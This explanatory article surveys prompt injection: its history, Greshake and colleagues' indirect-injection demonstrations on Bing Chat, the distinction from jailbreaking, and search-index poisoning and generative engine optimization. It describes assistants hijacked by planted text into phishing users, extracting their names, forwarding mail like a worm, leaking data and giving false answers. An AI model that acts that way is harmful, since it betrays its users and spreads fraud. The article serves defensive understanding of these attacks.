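# Downstream harms of prompt injection: poisoned search results, data leaks through plugins, and related damage

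## How assistants read outside text, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is a security weakness of software built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. It happens when a model follows instructions in text that it should only have read. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the page contains a sentence meant for the assistant rather than for human readers, and the assistant follows it. The attacker needs no password or contact with the victim and only has to write something that the assistant will later read.

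A stranger has little opportunity to attack a chatbot that only talks with its user. Assistants now also search the web, open email and act in other programs, which gives strangers many more opportunities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed seventeen products or features in which prompt injection had let data out between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's Bard and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. They mostly did not fix the way the model reads text, which is much harder.

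### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses the example of a user who wants an apartment and gives an assistant some criteria. Before the model processes the request, the application puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far in front of it. All of this goes into the context window, the single stream of text the model works from. At this point, only the developer, the user and the assistant have contributed to it.

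The model then writes a search query, which the application sends to a search engine or a private collection of documents. The application adds the results to the context window too. This process is called retrieval, and it brings in text written by strangers. A landlord wrote the listing, and former tenants, or people posing as them, wrote the reviews. The application puts their words into the same stream as the developer's rules and the user's request. As Willison describes it, everything is "glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the short chunks of text that a model processes.

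Next the model may call a plugin, which lets an assistant read from or act on another service, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a booking site. Later products call plugins "tools", "connectors" or "MCP servers", the last named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The model writes a request, the application carries it out, and the result returns to the context window as more text. A plugin can both bring text in and send it out. For example, a mailbox plugin brings in messages from anyone who knows the user's address, and it may also send mail. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the word "agent" for software that repeats this loop, feeding the result of each step into the next prompt. An agent may repeat the loop many times before its user looks at anything.

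Finally, the application shows an answer, which can include links, previews and pictures as well as text. To display a picture, the user's device has to request it from the server that holds it. OpenAI has warned that the address in such a request can carry private information that the server's owner can then read, and that the request may run in the background without the user noticing. An outbound channel is any route by which an assistant's output can reach an outside party, such as a loaded image, a web request or a sent message.

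OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from security engineering to describe this layout. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the apartment request, the sources are the listing, the reviews and any incoming mail, while the sinks are the plugin calls and the links. The company argues that an attacker needs both, which holds for theft and unwanted purchases but less well for bad advice. An assistant that recommends the wrong apartment does harm through the answer itself, which a product can't remove the way it could remove a plugin.

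Developers intend some of this text to count for more than the rest. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how the company trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system's first, then the developer's, then the user's, and a tool's output last. A model that follows this ranking should ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output. Training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking, but nothing in the context window enforces it, so even a well-trained model will still sometimes break it.

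### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the injected text, for example by typing a command into a translation service instead of a sentence to translate. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes from a page, email or file that the assistant reads while working for someone else.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect form in recruitment software. An employer instructs a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate has no access to the employer's system, but the employer, who runs the model, gets the bad result. NIST says more generally that a third party mounts the indirect attack and that the harm often falls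 on the model's user.

People who work on prompt injection still define it differently, and the differences affect how to interpret claims about how common or curable it is. David C places the fault in the application, where developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. OpenAI describes prompt injection as a kind of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model, which excludes attacks by the user. Willison has complained that many people now use the term for tricking a model into saying something embarrassing, which is closer to jailbreaking, where the person using a model tries to make it break its developer's rules. The definition at the head of this section, text that a model should treat as material to read but follows as an instruction, covers both the direct form and the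 indirect form, which causes nearly all the harm to bystanders.

### How the problem got its name

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers were starting to build services on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. They joined a fixed instruction, such as one to translate, to whatever the customer typed. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which the customer's text contained a competing instruction and GPT-3 followed that one instead, even when the fixed part of the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, Willison (2022) called the examples a security exploit in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name. He later found that a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had already used it in May 2022 (Willison, 2025).

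Within days, Twitter users publicly demonstrated prompt injection on a recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data separately too. By April 2023 he had added a note saying this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

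David C thinks the analogy has become dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a cure. A database handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce that distinction, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged outsider tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should limit what a fooled model can do. He is judging present designs and does not prove that a better one is impossible, but his claim fits well with vendors' record of blocking the routes by which data leaks out rather than keeping injected instructions from getting in.

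In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) presented a framework for composing hostile inputs and reported early measurements of two attacks. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen text, and in prompt leaking, the attacker extracts the developer's instructions. The attacker was the user in every test. Across 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved the stated aim) was 58.6 percent for hijacking and 23.6 percent for leaking. The same hijacking test succeeded only 13.8 percent of the time on text-ada-001, a much smaller GPT-3 model. Hijacking plausibly failed more often on weaker models because they were worse at following instructions of any kind. The models are long obsolete, so the figures have only historical interest.

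### Greshake and colleagues, 2023

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined hostile prompts written by someone other than the user and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They argued that once an application retrieves outside documents, having the model process an untrusted page resembles running a stranger's program. They supported this with demonstrations on three kinds of system.

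For the first kind, the team built chat applications on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and gave them mock tools for searching, viewing the user's current web page, fetching a web address, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and storing notes in memory. The tools returned only content the team had prepared, and the applications could not contact any real site. The team had designed them as guesses about future products before Bing Chat or ChatGPT's plugins existed, and the guesses turned out to be close.

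The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's browser. The team opened local pages containing planted text, so that nobody else could come across them. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type and draws on nearby files.

The paper sorts the threats into six classes: information gathering, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and loss of availability. In the information-gathering demonstration, the planted text told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name but not how. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether the user wrote under a real name. Once it had a name, it used the name to press the user to open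 a link. In the fraud demonstration, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify an account, and it added a time limit without being told to. Greshake and colleagues observed from such sessions that an attacker may only need to state a goal.

In the malware category, the team showed Bing Chat placing harmful links in its answers, and a mock email assistant that read an incoming message, looked in the address book and forwarded the message, spreading the planted text like a computer worm. In the intrusion category, a mock assistant fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server. Another stored part of the planted text in its memory, behaved normally after a reset, and fell back under the attacker's control when the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation. The team's test instruction in these cases was to talk like a pirate, which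 is harmless and easy to spot. Copilot also belongs in this category. Planted text could steer its suggestions in small examples, but it had considerably less effect inside larger programs.

The manipulated-content tests are closest to everyday use. Bing Chat gave false summaries of search results, denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and slanted its political answers to suit a reader described to it, even on topics the planted text had never mentioned. When the team had it avoid *The New York Times*, it searched for justification and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge as evidence that the newspaper had lost its credibility, which the article did not say. A user who saw the citation but did not open it would have found the claim more convincing.

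To test attacks on availability, the team made Bing Chat time out on busywork or garble its own search queries. They also got it to stop searching, often but not every time. After a garbled query, it sometimes invented an answer and cited the irrelevant results below it.

Across the classes, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak into the chat, but the same sort of text got through when it arrived inside a page. Microsoft seemed to have filtered the conversation but not the pages Bing Chat read.

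These tests show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would have worked. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates and left that measurement to later work. They also left open whether real users would believe a manipulated assistant, and conceded that some of the outputs were blatant. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, and Bing Chat was a closed product that could change from day to day, so nobody can repeat the tests exactly. However, they said their planted texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests that success was not rare in the systems of the time. They told OpenAI and Microsoft what they had found.

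Those systems are gone, and newer models are harder to fool with a plain command. OpenAI reports that attackers have responded by using con artists' techniques. In one attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, the planted text was an email that read like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. The attack worked half the time in testing. The 2023 paper's account of the consequences still applies.

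### Four kinds of downstream harm

Downstream harm is the damage that results when a model follows planted instructions or treats planted claims as true. A model may follow a planted instruction to send a file somewhere, but if the application blocks the transfer, the injection has succeeded without leaking any data.

NIST groups the damage from indirect injection by whether the attacker violates availability, integrity or privacy. Its integrity group includes both false summaries and hijacked agents that perform an attacker's task. These are worth separating because a false summary does harm only if a person acts on it, and that person has a chance to check it first, while a payment made by a hijacked agent goes through whether or not anyone checks. Splitting integrity this way gives four kinds of harm.

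Wrong answers are answers that planted text has made false, slanted or incomplete. For example, an assistant might recommend a worse apartment because whoever wrote the listing included a line aimed at the assistant, or it might pass along a fraudulent link as a helpful suggestion. Often the answer looks normal, and the user never learns that a better one existed.

A data leak, which security engineers call exfiltration, happens when private data reaches someone with no right to it. For prompt injection to cause a leak, the assistant must be able to see private data, read untrusted text and send information out. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to deal with overnight email, and one message causes it to find the user's bank statements and share them with the message's sender.

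An unwanted action is anything an assistant does through its plugins that its user did not ask for, such as sending a message, buying something, deleting a file or writing a false note into its own memory. The possible damage depends on which plugins the assistant has. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

Loss of service means that an assistant stops answering, slows down or loses some function, such as search. This can harm the provider as well as the user, since the provider pays for the computing that a pointless task uses.

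One incident can belong to two kinds. The agent that shares the bank statements has both leaked data and taken an action nobody wanted.

The word "believed" in the definition of downstream harm extends it to cases at the edge of prompt injection. A planted page can contain no instruction, only a falsehood that the model repeats. NIST lists the poisoning of a document collection among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, but Willison uses the term more narrowly. When a reader objected in August 2026 that an exploit he had written about involved no planted instruction that the model followed, Willison (2026) agreed that it was not classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack". The distinction matters to engineers because a filter that looks for commands will not catch an apartment listing that contains only a false rent.

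## How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking

A March 2024 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by their targets. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it works because the application combines its developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text. Willison says that without this combination, an attack is not prompt injection.

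Nobody can jailbreak a model that has no safety filters, because it has no rules to break, but prompt injection can still work on it. If its owner connects it to a mailbox, a stranger's email may get it to send out the owner's password-reset messages. Some programmers want unfiltered models because filters can misfire on innocent requests, such as a question about how to kill all the Apache processes on a server, where "kill" means stopping a program. Willison has seen people who dislike filters dismiss prompt injection as another argument about censorship, even though an attack could expose their own email.

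He also thought prompt injection was far more serious. He said the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and the worst was a model helping someone commit a crime they could not have managed alone, though he had heard of no real example of that. He was writing about the models of early 2024, and jailbreaks become more useful to criminals as models become more capable, so his view of which is more serious is less certain than his distinction between the two.

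### Two cases, compared on five points

In a jailbreak, a user might disguise a request for a napalm recipe so that the chatbot supplies it despite its rules.

In the second, an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. In one message, a stranger tells the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The assistant writes the summary and forwards the figures.

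Unlike the recipe, the forwarded spreadsheet breaks none of the developer's content rules, since it contains only sales figures and forwarding files is part of an email assistant's job. The assistant would have been right to send the same file to the same address if the worker had asked. A filter that inspected only the outgoing message therefore could not distinguish the theft from a legitimate request.

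| | Jailbreak (the recipe) | Indirect prompt injection (the spreadsheet) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The user | A stranger who emails the user |
| Who is harmed | Other people, if the user acts on the answer, and the developer's reputation | The user and the user's employer |
| Which boundary is crossed | The developer's content rules | The user's authority over the mailbox |
| What counts as success | The model produces the forbidden content | The stranger receives the file |
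| Who can fix it | Mainly the company that trains the model | Mainly whoever builds the application and sets its permissions |

The available countermeasures depend on who wrote the malicious text. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists banning the account, checking identities and limiting the number of queries among the defences against a hostile user. These can work because the attacker is a customer, but in the email case the account belongs to the victim.

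*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants that run many web searches and write long reports, draws similar boundaries. A malicious user attacks at the boundary between user and agent, and a hostile publisher attacks where web pages enter. The study also separates the goals that each attacker threatens. Safety means that the agent does not turn a harmful request into a usable harmful report, while control-flow integrity means that its plans and tool calls follow the user's intent. The assistant that forwarded the spreadsheet would pass a test of safety in this sense but fail one of control-flow integrity. It would also fail on confidentiality, which the study treats as a separate goal.

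A grader can usually tell whether a jailbreak succeeded by reading the model's answer, but to judge an injection they also need to know what the user asked for and what the application did. Researchers have built separate test sets for the two problems. Vassilev and colleagues list HarmBench and JailbreakBench for jailbreaks, and AgentDojo for agents hijacked by data their tools return.

Better training can reduce both kinds of attack, so responsibility for fixing them differs only in degree. A company that trains a model can tighten its content rules without knowing what its customers have built, but only the builder of the email application knows that a summarising feature doesn't need to send mail.

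Direct prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the victim may be the business that runs the application. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a user who manipulates an agent's tool calls until it runs the attacker's own commands on the database behind the service. This attack can succeed without the model producing any forbidden text.

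### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article in which the systems architect Norm Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

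Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the notes was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, but no way to specify which to use for each file.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. If the compiler had used only the customer's authority to open the billing file, the system would have refused access. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the command covered only some of the system's permissions. Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the notes. A customer without a capability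 for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

The email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the worker's authority to read and send mail, and a stranger who lacks that authority gets the assistant to use it on the stranger's behalf. Part of Hardy's remedy also applies here. An application could give the assistant permission to read the morning's mail and nothing else. The stranger could then still distort the summary but could not obtain the spreadsheet.

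Tymshare's first remedy works less well for language models. The compiler's programmer knew whether each line of code served the company or the customer, so the program could specify whose authority it was using. A language model generates a request to send an email from everything in its context window, so nobody can reliably trace the request to one author.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent some useful products, such as an assistant that reads incoming invoices and pays them for the user.

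The recipe case is a weaker example of a confused deputy. The user only gets the model to share knowledge that its developer wanted it to withhold, without borrowing anyone's authority over a mailbox or a file.

### Why some taxonomies combine the two

Several reference works that security teams use group jailbreaking with prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, ranks prompt injection first (OWASP, 2024). According to the programming site Real Python, its entry on prompt injection describes jailbreaking as a form of the attack in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection,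 according to the security company Pillar Security.

An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy included jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in a note also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues use a broader category, the "direct prompting attack", for any attack by a model's primary user. Within it, they define direct prompt injection by how the text arrives, as user instructions that the application appends to more trusted ones. They define a jailbreak by its aim, which is to get around restrictions on the model's output, so the same message can be both. Indirect prompt injection has its own category because a third party carries it out.

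The document still uses some of the old terms alongside the new ones. Its index calls the whole category of direct prompting attacks "Prompt Injection", and its section on defences refers to people reaching a model's harmful capabilities "through direct prompt injection", which would usually be a jailbreak under the document's own definitions.

There are good reasons to treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as one failure. In both, someone writes text that makes a model misbehave, and many of the same techniques work. Vassilev and colleagues note that many defences against direct attacks can also be adapted to indirect ones. Both attacks also violate the ranking that OpenAI trains its models to follow. A jailbreak lets the user override the developer, and an indirect injection lets a tool's output override the user. A model that always obeyed the higher-ranked party would resist both.

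Prompt injection and jailbreaking may also share a mechanism. Willison has discussed research on "role confusion", in which a model misidentifies the source of a text, partly because of how the text is written. When the researchers rewrote hostile texts in a slightly different style without changing the meaning, the average attack success rate in their dataset fell from 61 to 10 percent. One of their examples was a jailbreak, in which a user requested drug-making instructions, but they consider role confusion a key obstacle to stopping prompt injection as well.

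Others have moved towards Willison's view. Sander Schulhoff, who writes for the teaching site Learn Prompting, had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. He concluded in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that they were distinct problems.

The combined category suits people who train models, because they are trying to correct one tendency. It is less suitable for people who build or buy applications. Willison warns that a product sold as a prompt injection detector may have been trained only on jailbreaks. It might then block the request for napalm but let through the instruction to forward the sales figures, which contains nothing alarming and is dangerous only because of what the application can do. Pillar Security has found product pages that advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks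 the products cover. Someone who relied on OWASP's 2025 definition could easily buy the wrong one.

The choice of category also affects how people interpret risk rankings. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that prompt injection again came first in the OWASP (2026) list, which practitioners helped to rank, even though recorded incidents were relatively few. Because the list combines prompt injection and jailbreaking, the ranking doesn't show which attack practitioners fear more.

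### Hard cases

**Extracting a system prompt.** Suppose a user talks a customer-service chatbot into revealing its developer's standing instructions. If the developer told the model to keep them secret, this is a jailbreak, because the user has made the model break a developer's rule. It is also prompt injection under Willison's definition, because the application joined the user's text to the trusted prompt. Under the narrower definition, it matters what the user's text was for. A chatbot is supposed to treat that text as a request, while a translation service is only supposed to translate it. If the translation service reveals its prompt, it has followed text it should only have translated, so the attack is prompt injection under both definitions.

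The victim in either case is the developer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a prompt can be a commercial secret, and they cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 percent of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The same approach can extract a database row or a document that the application was meant only to summarise. The idea of a confused deputy fits here again, since the model can read something that the user can't. OWASP avoids classifying the problem by giving it its own entry, called "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and "hidden context exposure" in the 2026 edition, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026).

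A user copies an article from a hostile site into a chat and asks for a summary, without noticing that the article contains an instruction for the assistant. In *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, the blogger chipkkang9 classes this as accidental direct injection because the instruction arrives in the user's own message. On the five points above, though, it looks much more like indirect injection, because a stranger wrote the text and exploits the user's authority, and the user suffers the harm.

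Calling an injection in pasted text "direct" does reflect a practical difficulty. Models trained to follow OpenAI's ranking give a user's words more weight than a tool's output, and pasted text arrives among the user's words. A model may therefore follow a pasted instruction that it would have ignored on a web page.

Uploaded images raise the same problem, since they can contain instructions that the user may have no way to notice. In October 2023, Riley Goodside gave GPT-4 an image that looked like an empty white square and asked what was written in it. The model answered that it did not know and mentioned a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora, following instructions hidden in the image. Someone who had received that image from a stranger could have uploaded it in good faith.

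Some assistants accept links that open a conversation with text already typed in the input box. The stranger who made the link wrote the text, but the model receives it as the user's message and has no reason to treat it as data rather than instructions. The application is at fault because it presents a stranger's words as the user's. Judged by who wrote the text, who is harmed and which boundary is crossed, this attack belongs with indirect prompt injection, even though no outside document enters the context window. The application's builder can fix it, for example by requiring the user to review the text before sending it, whereas training the model to distrust its user would make the product worse.

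An attacker can put a known jailbreak into a web page, and some planted prompts on the public web do contain jailbreak language. Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection because it can help an attacker override the developer's instructions. The attack is still prompt injection if a stranger planted the text and the assistant's user is harmed. Investigators can learn from the wording how the attacker tried to manipulate the model, but not whose authority the attacker wanted to use.

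People can also use prompt injection to carry out a jailbreak. Developers write some of an application's content rules into its system prompt, as OpenAI did with many of the limits on what ChatGPT could draw with the image generator DALL-E 3. A user who overrides those rules has used prompt injection, in Willison's sense, to jailbreak the application. Luo and colleagues describe deep research agents that refused a harmful request when it came on its own but wrote a harmful report after someone tampered with the research plan.

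Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison has described an assistant that answered questions from the documentation of LLM, his command-line program. When a user asked about the meaning of life, the assistant answered as a gerbil. The documentation didn't cover the subject, but the search method always returned the closest match, however poor. Here, that was a set of release notes with a sample prompt about a witty gerbil who loved snacks, and the model followed the sample. Willison called this an "accidental indirect prompt injection". It could not have been a jailbreak, because there was no attacker and it broke no content rule.

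### Would training against jailbreaks stop injection?

If the two attacks were really one failure, a company that trained its model to resist jailbreaks might expect injection to stop as well. The argument has three premises:

1. In both attacks, the model follows an instruction that it should not have followed.
2. Training against jailbreaks teaches the model to recognise such instructions and refuse them.
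3. Injected instructions have the same recognisable features as jailbreaks.

It would follow that a model with enough of this training refuses injected instructions too.

The first premise is true. The second is true of the instructions that the training covers, which ask for forbidden content or use familiar disguises. The third is false, because a request to forward the sales figures does neither, and the worker might make the same request in the same words. The only difference is who is asking, which a model that judges requests by their content has not learned to consider. If training made it refuse every such request, the worker would lose a function they need.

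Willison supports this point with an example and does not measure how far jailbreak training carries over. Some of it probably does, because planted text that uses jailbreak wording, or asks for something the developer forbids to everyone, has the features the model learned to recognise. The third premise is therefore true of some injections, but an attacker can also ask politely for a spreadsheet, and that request has none of those features.

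A company could train a model to resist injection by showing it the same request from a user in one example and from an email in another, so that it learns to obey only the first. OpenAI has used this approach in its training on ranked instructions. But a developer cannot assume that a model has had this training just because it refuses to explain how to make napalm, and even a well-trained model sometimes follows a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one. Willison considers even a 99 percent success rate a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining one percent.

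The second premise also has a weakness, because refusal is often the wrong response to an injected instruction. A chatbot asked how to make napalm can decline and stop, but an assistant summarizing forty emails should ignore a hostile sentence in one of them and finish the summary. In Greshake and colleagues' tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak. If it had done the same for a jailbreak in a web page, anyone with a website could have shut down a visitor's session.

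## What it means to poison a search index

Poisoning a search index means placing or altering documents so that a search system returns them and they mislead the person or language model reading the results. The index is the stored, ranked collection of documents from which the system draws its results. Assistants find pages through this index, and a planted page can mislead an assistant only if the assistant finds it.

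People use "poisoning a search index" to describe four activities that need very different kinds of access. Suppose a landlord wants AI assistants to recommend a damp apartment. He could build a website about renting in the city and hope that search engines rank it. He could comment on a forum thread that already ranks highly. If a letting agency runs an assistant over its own files, he could try to get a document into those files. Or he could interfere with the search service so that his page appears in the results whether or not it would have ranked.

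Luo and colleagues survey 34 studies of search and research agents and grade attackers by capability, from C0 (no attacker) to C6. C4 is a malicious user and C5 is an eavesdropper who watches an agent's queries, so neither poisons an index. The other levels match the landlord's options, the last of which corresponds to two levels.

| What the attacker does | Access needed | Level | Studies, out of 34 |
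|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes pages for search engines to rank | A website | C1 | 23 |
| Edits pages that already rank | An account on a forum, wiki or review site | C2 | 3 |
| Adds documents to a private collection | Permission to write to it, or a way to get a document accepted | None | Mostly outside the survey |
| Inserts entries into the result list | An advertisement, or control of a search tool or proxy | C3 | 2 |
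| Controls the search supply chain | Control of a search or crawling service | C6 | 0 |

The levels run from weakest to strongest, but a higher level is not always harder for the attacker to reach. Posting a comment takes a free account and a few minutes, while a new website has to compete with every other page on its subject. Most researchers have nevertheless studied attacks that use a new website.

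Private collections have no level of their own because they vary so much. A hospital's library of treatment guidelines may be closed to everyone but a few editors, while anybody can add a document to a mailbox by sending an email. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, complain that research on poisoning private collections generally takes write access for granted, which is often unrealistic when a company controls what goes in. (An assistant's saved memory is also a private collection, and one that an attacker may be able to reach through the assistant itself.)

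An attacker at C3 may leave the index untouched. A compromised proxy between the agent and the search engine can add an entry that the engine never returned, and an engineer who inspects the index will find nothing wrong. Strictly speaking, this is tampering with results rather than poisoning an index, but the agent can't tell the difference. Luo and colleagues exclude break-ins to the index itself from their survey.

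### From search spam to generative engine optimization

Website owners manipulated search results long before language models read them. Google's spam policies still describe the old methods. Keyword stuffing fills a page with search terms to raise its ranking. Hidden text does the same with words that visitors can't easily see. Cloaking shows search engines one page and visitors another, such as travel advice to Google and discount drugs to visitors.

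Luo and colleagues point out that a research agent's page requests have recognisable features, so a site could use cloaking in reverse, showing false content only to the agent. A reader who opened the citation to check it would see a harmless page. None of the studies in their survey tests this.

Search engine optimization, or making a site rank higher, has always included legitimate work as well as spam. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) proposed an equivalent for search products that write answers, called generative engine optimization. They were worried about website owners, who lose visitors when a search engine answers the question itself. Because these products do not simply list sites in order, the researchers measured a site's visibility by its share of the answer. Their main measure counts the words in sentences that cite the site, gives less weight to later sentences,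 and scales the results so that all sites' shares add up to one.

The team took the top five Google results for each query and had a language model rewrite one of them, using nine methods in turn. GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer from the five pages. An unmodified page had an average share of 19.3 percent of the answer, close to an even split among five sources. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent and adding statistics to 25.2 percent, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7 percent. The paper's often-repeated claim of gains of "up to 40%" refers to the relative increase from 19.3 to 27.2. Google had already put all five pages in its top results, so the experiment did not test how to get a page into them.

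Because total visibility is fixed, one site can gain only if others lose. When the team optimized all five pages by adding citations, the lowest-ranked page gained 115 percent in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed this as a way for small businesses to compete with large ones, but it would help a fraudster with a new website just as much. The fixed total also gives honest owners a reason to optimize their own pages once their competitors have started.

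Wording can still decide which product an AI assistant recommends in 2026. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six products with identical specifications, different descriptions and reviews, and prices within 0.2 percent of the same figure. The team gave the addresses to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked them to rank the products. Products rewritten with CORE, a method that revises text in response to earlier rankings, came first for 66 to 76 percent of brands, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. The CORE texts had an advantage with ChatGPT because they had been revised using its earlier rankings. The assistants also did not have to find the pages themselves, since they were given the addresses.

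Kong and colleagues also checked whether the numbers in the rewritten descriptions agreed with the products' specifications. Their software flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the 2023 method of adding statistics, but only 6 of the 320 produced by the other four methods. Human reviewers agreed with the software on all 50 descriptions in a sample. A model told to add statistics, and given few to work with, probably makes them up. One of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples from 2023 may show the same problem. It adds a 70 percent rise in "robotic involvement" to an article about work without naming a source.

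The search companies' rules don't settle where legitimate optimization ends. In a March 2025 copy of its spam policies, Google defined spam as content designed to deceive users or to manipulate its systems into ranking it highly. The current definition also covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added this on 15 May 2026 as a clarification of its existing rules.

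Microsoft accepts generative engine optimization by name. Microsoft Bing's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* defines it very broadly, as "understanding how content participates in AI-driven experiences". Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's rewritten guidelines advise site owners on how to become a source for AI answers, but also treat content engineered to trigger citations as abuse. An owner who adds quotations because assistants tend to cite them is arguably both following that advice and committing that abuse.

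Luo and colleagues see a continuum from legitimate optimization to malicious manipulation, which seems right, but we can decide many cases by asking whether the page gives people and machines the same information and whether its owner can support what it says. A landlord who adds the real floor area to his listing passes both tests. If he invents a tenant satisfaction score, he fails the second, even if nothing on the page is hidden.

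Search engines can also enforce rules more easily against someone who owns a website, because they can demote the site. Google prohibits publishing third-party material on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking, but it says that forums and comment sections do not break this rule. Its general ban on manipulation could still apply to a planted comment, though demoting the thread would also push down everyone else's posts.

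### Two conditions for a wrong answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what a planted document has to do. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model writes an answer from them. The retrieval condition is that the planted text must be among the documents the system fetches. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer when it has that text in front of it. As probabilities:

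P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(relied on, given retrieved)

"Harm" here means that the answer contains the planted claim, whether or not anybody acts on it. The formula also assumes that the model would not have made the claim anyway, which is a safe assumption for a claim about an invented restaurant but not for a common misconception.

Zou and colleagues tested three collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from web pages, each holding 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each question, such as naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. They added five false texts per question. The system fetched the five texts most similar to the question and passed them to a model. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions in the three collections. Without the attack, the system answered 70 to 83 percent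 of the questions correctly.

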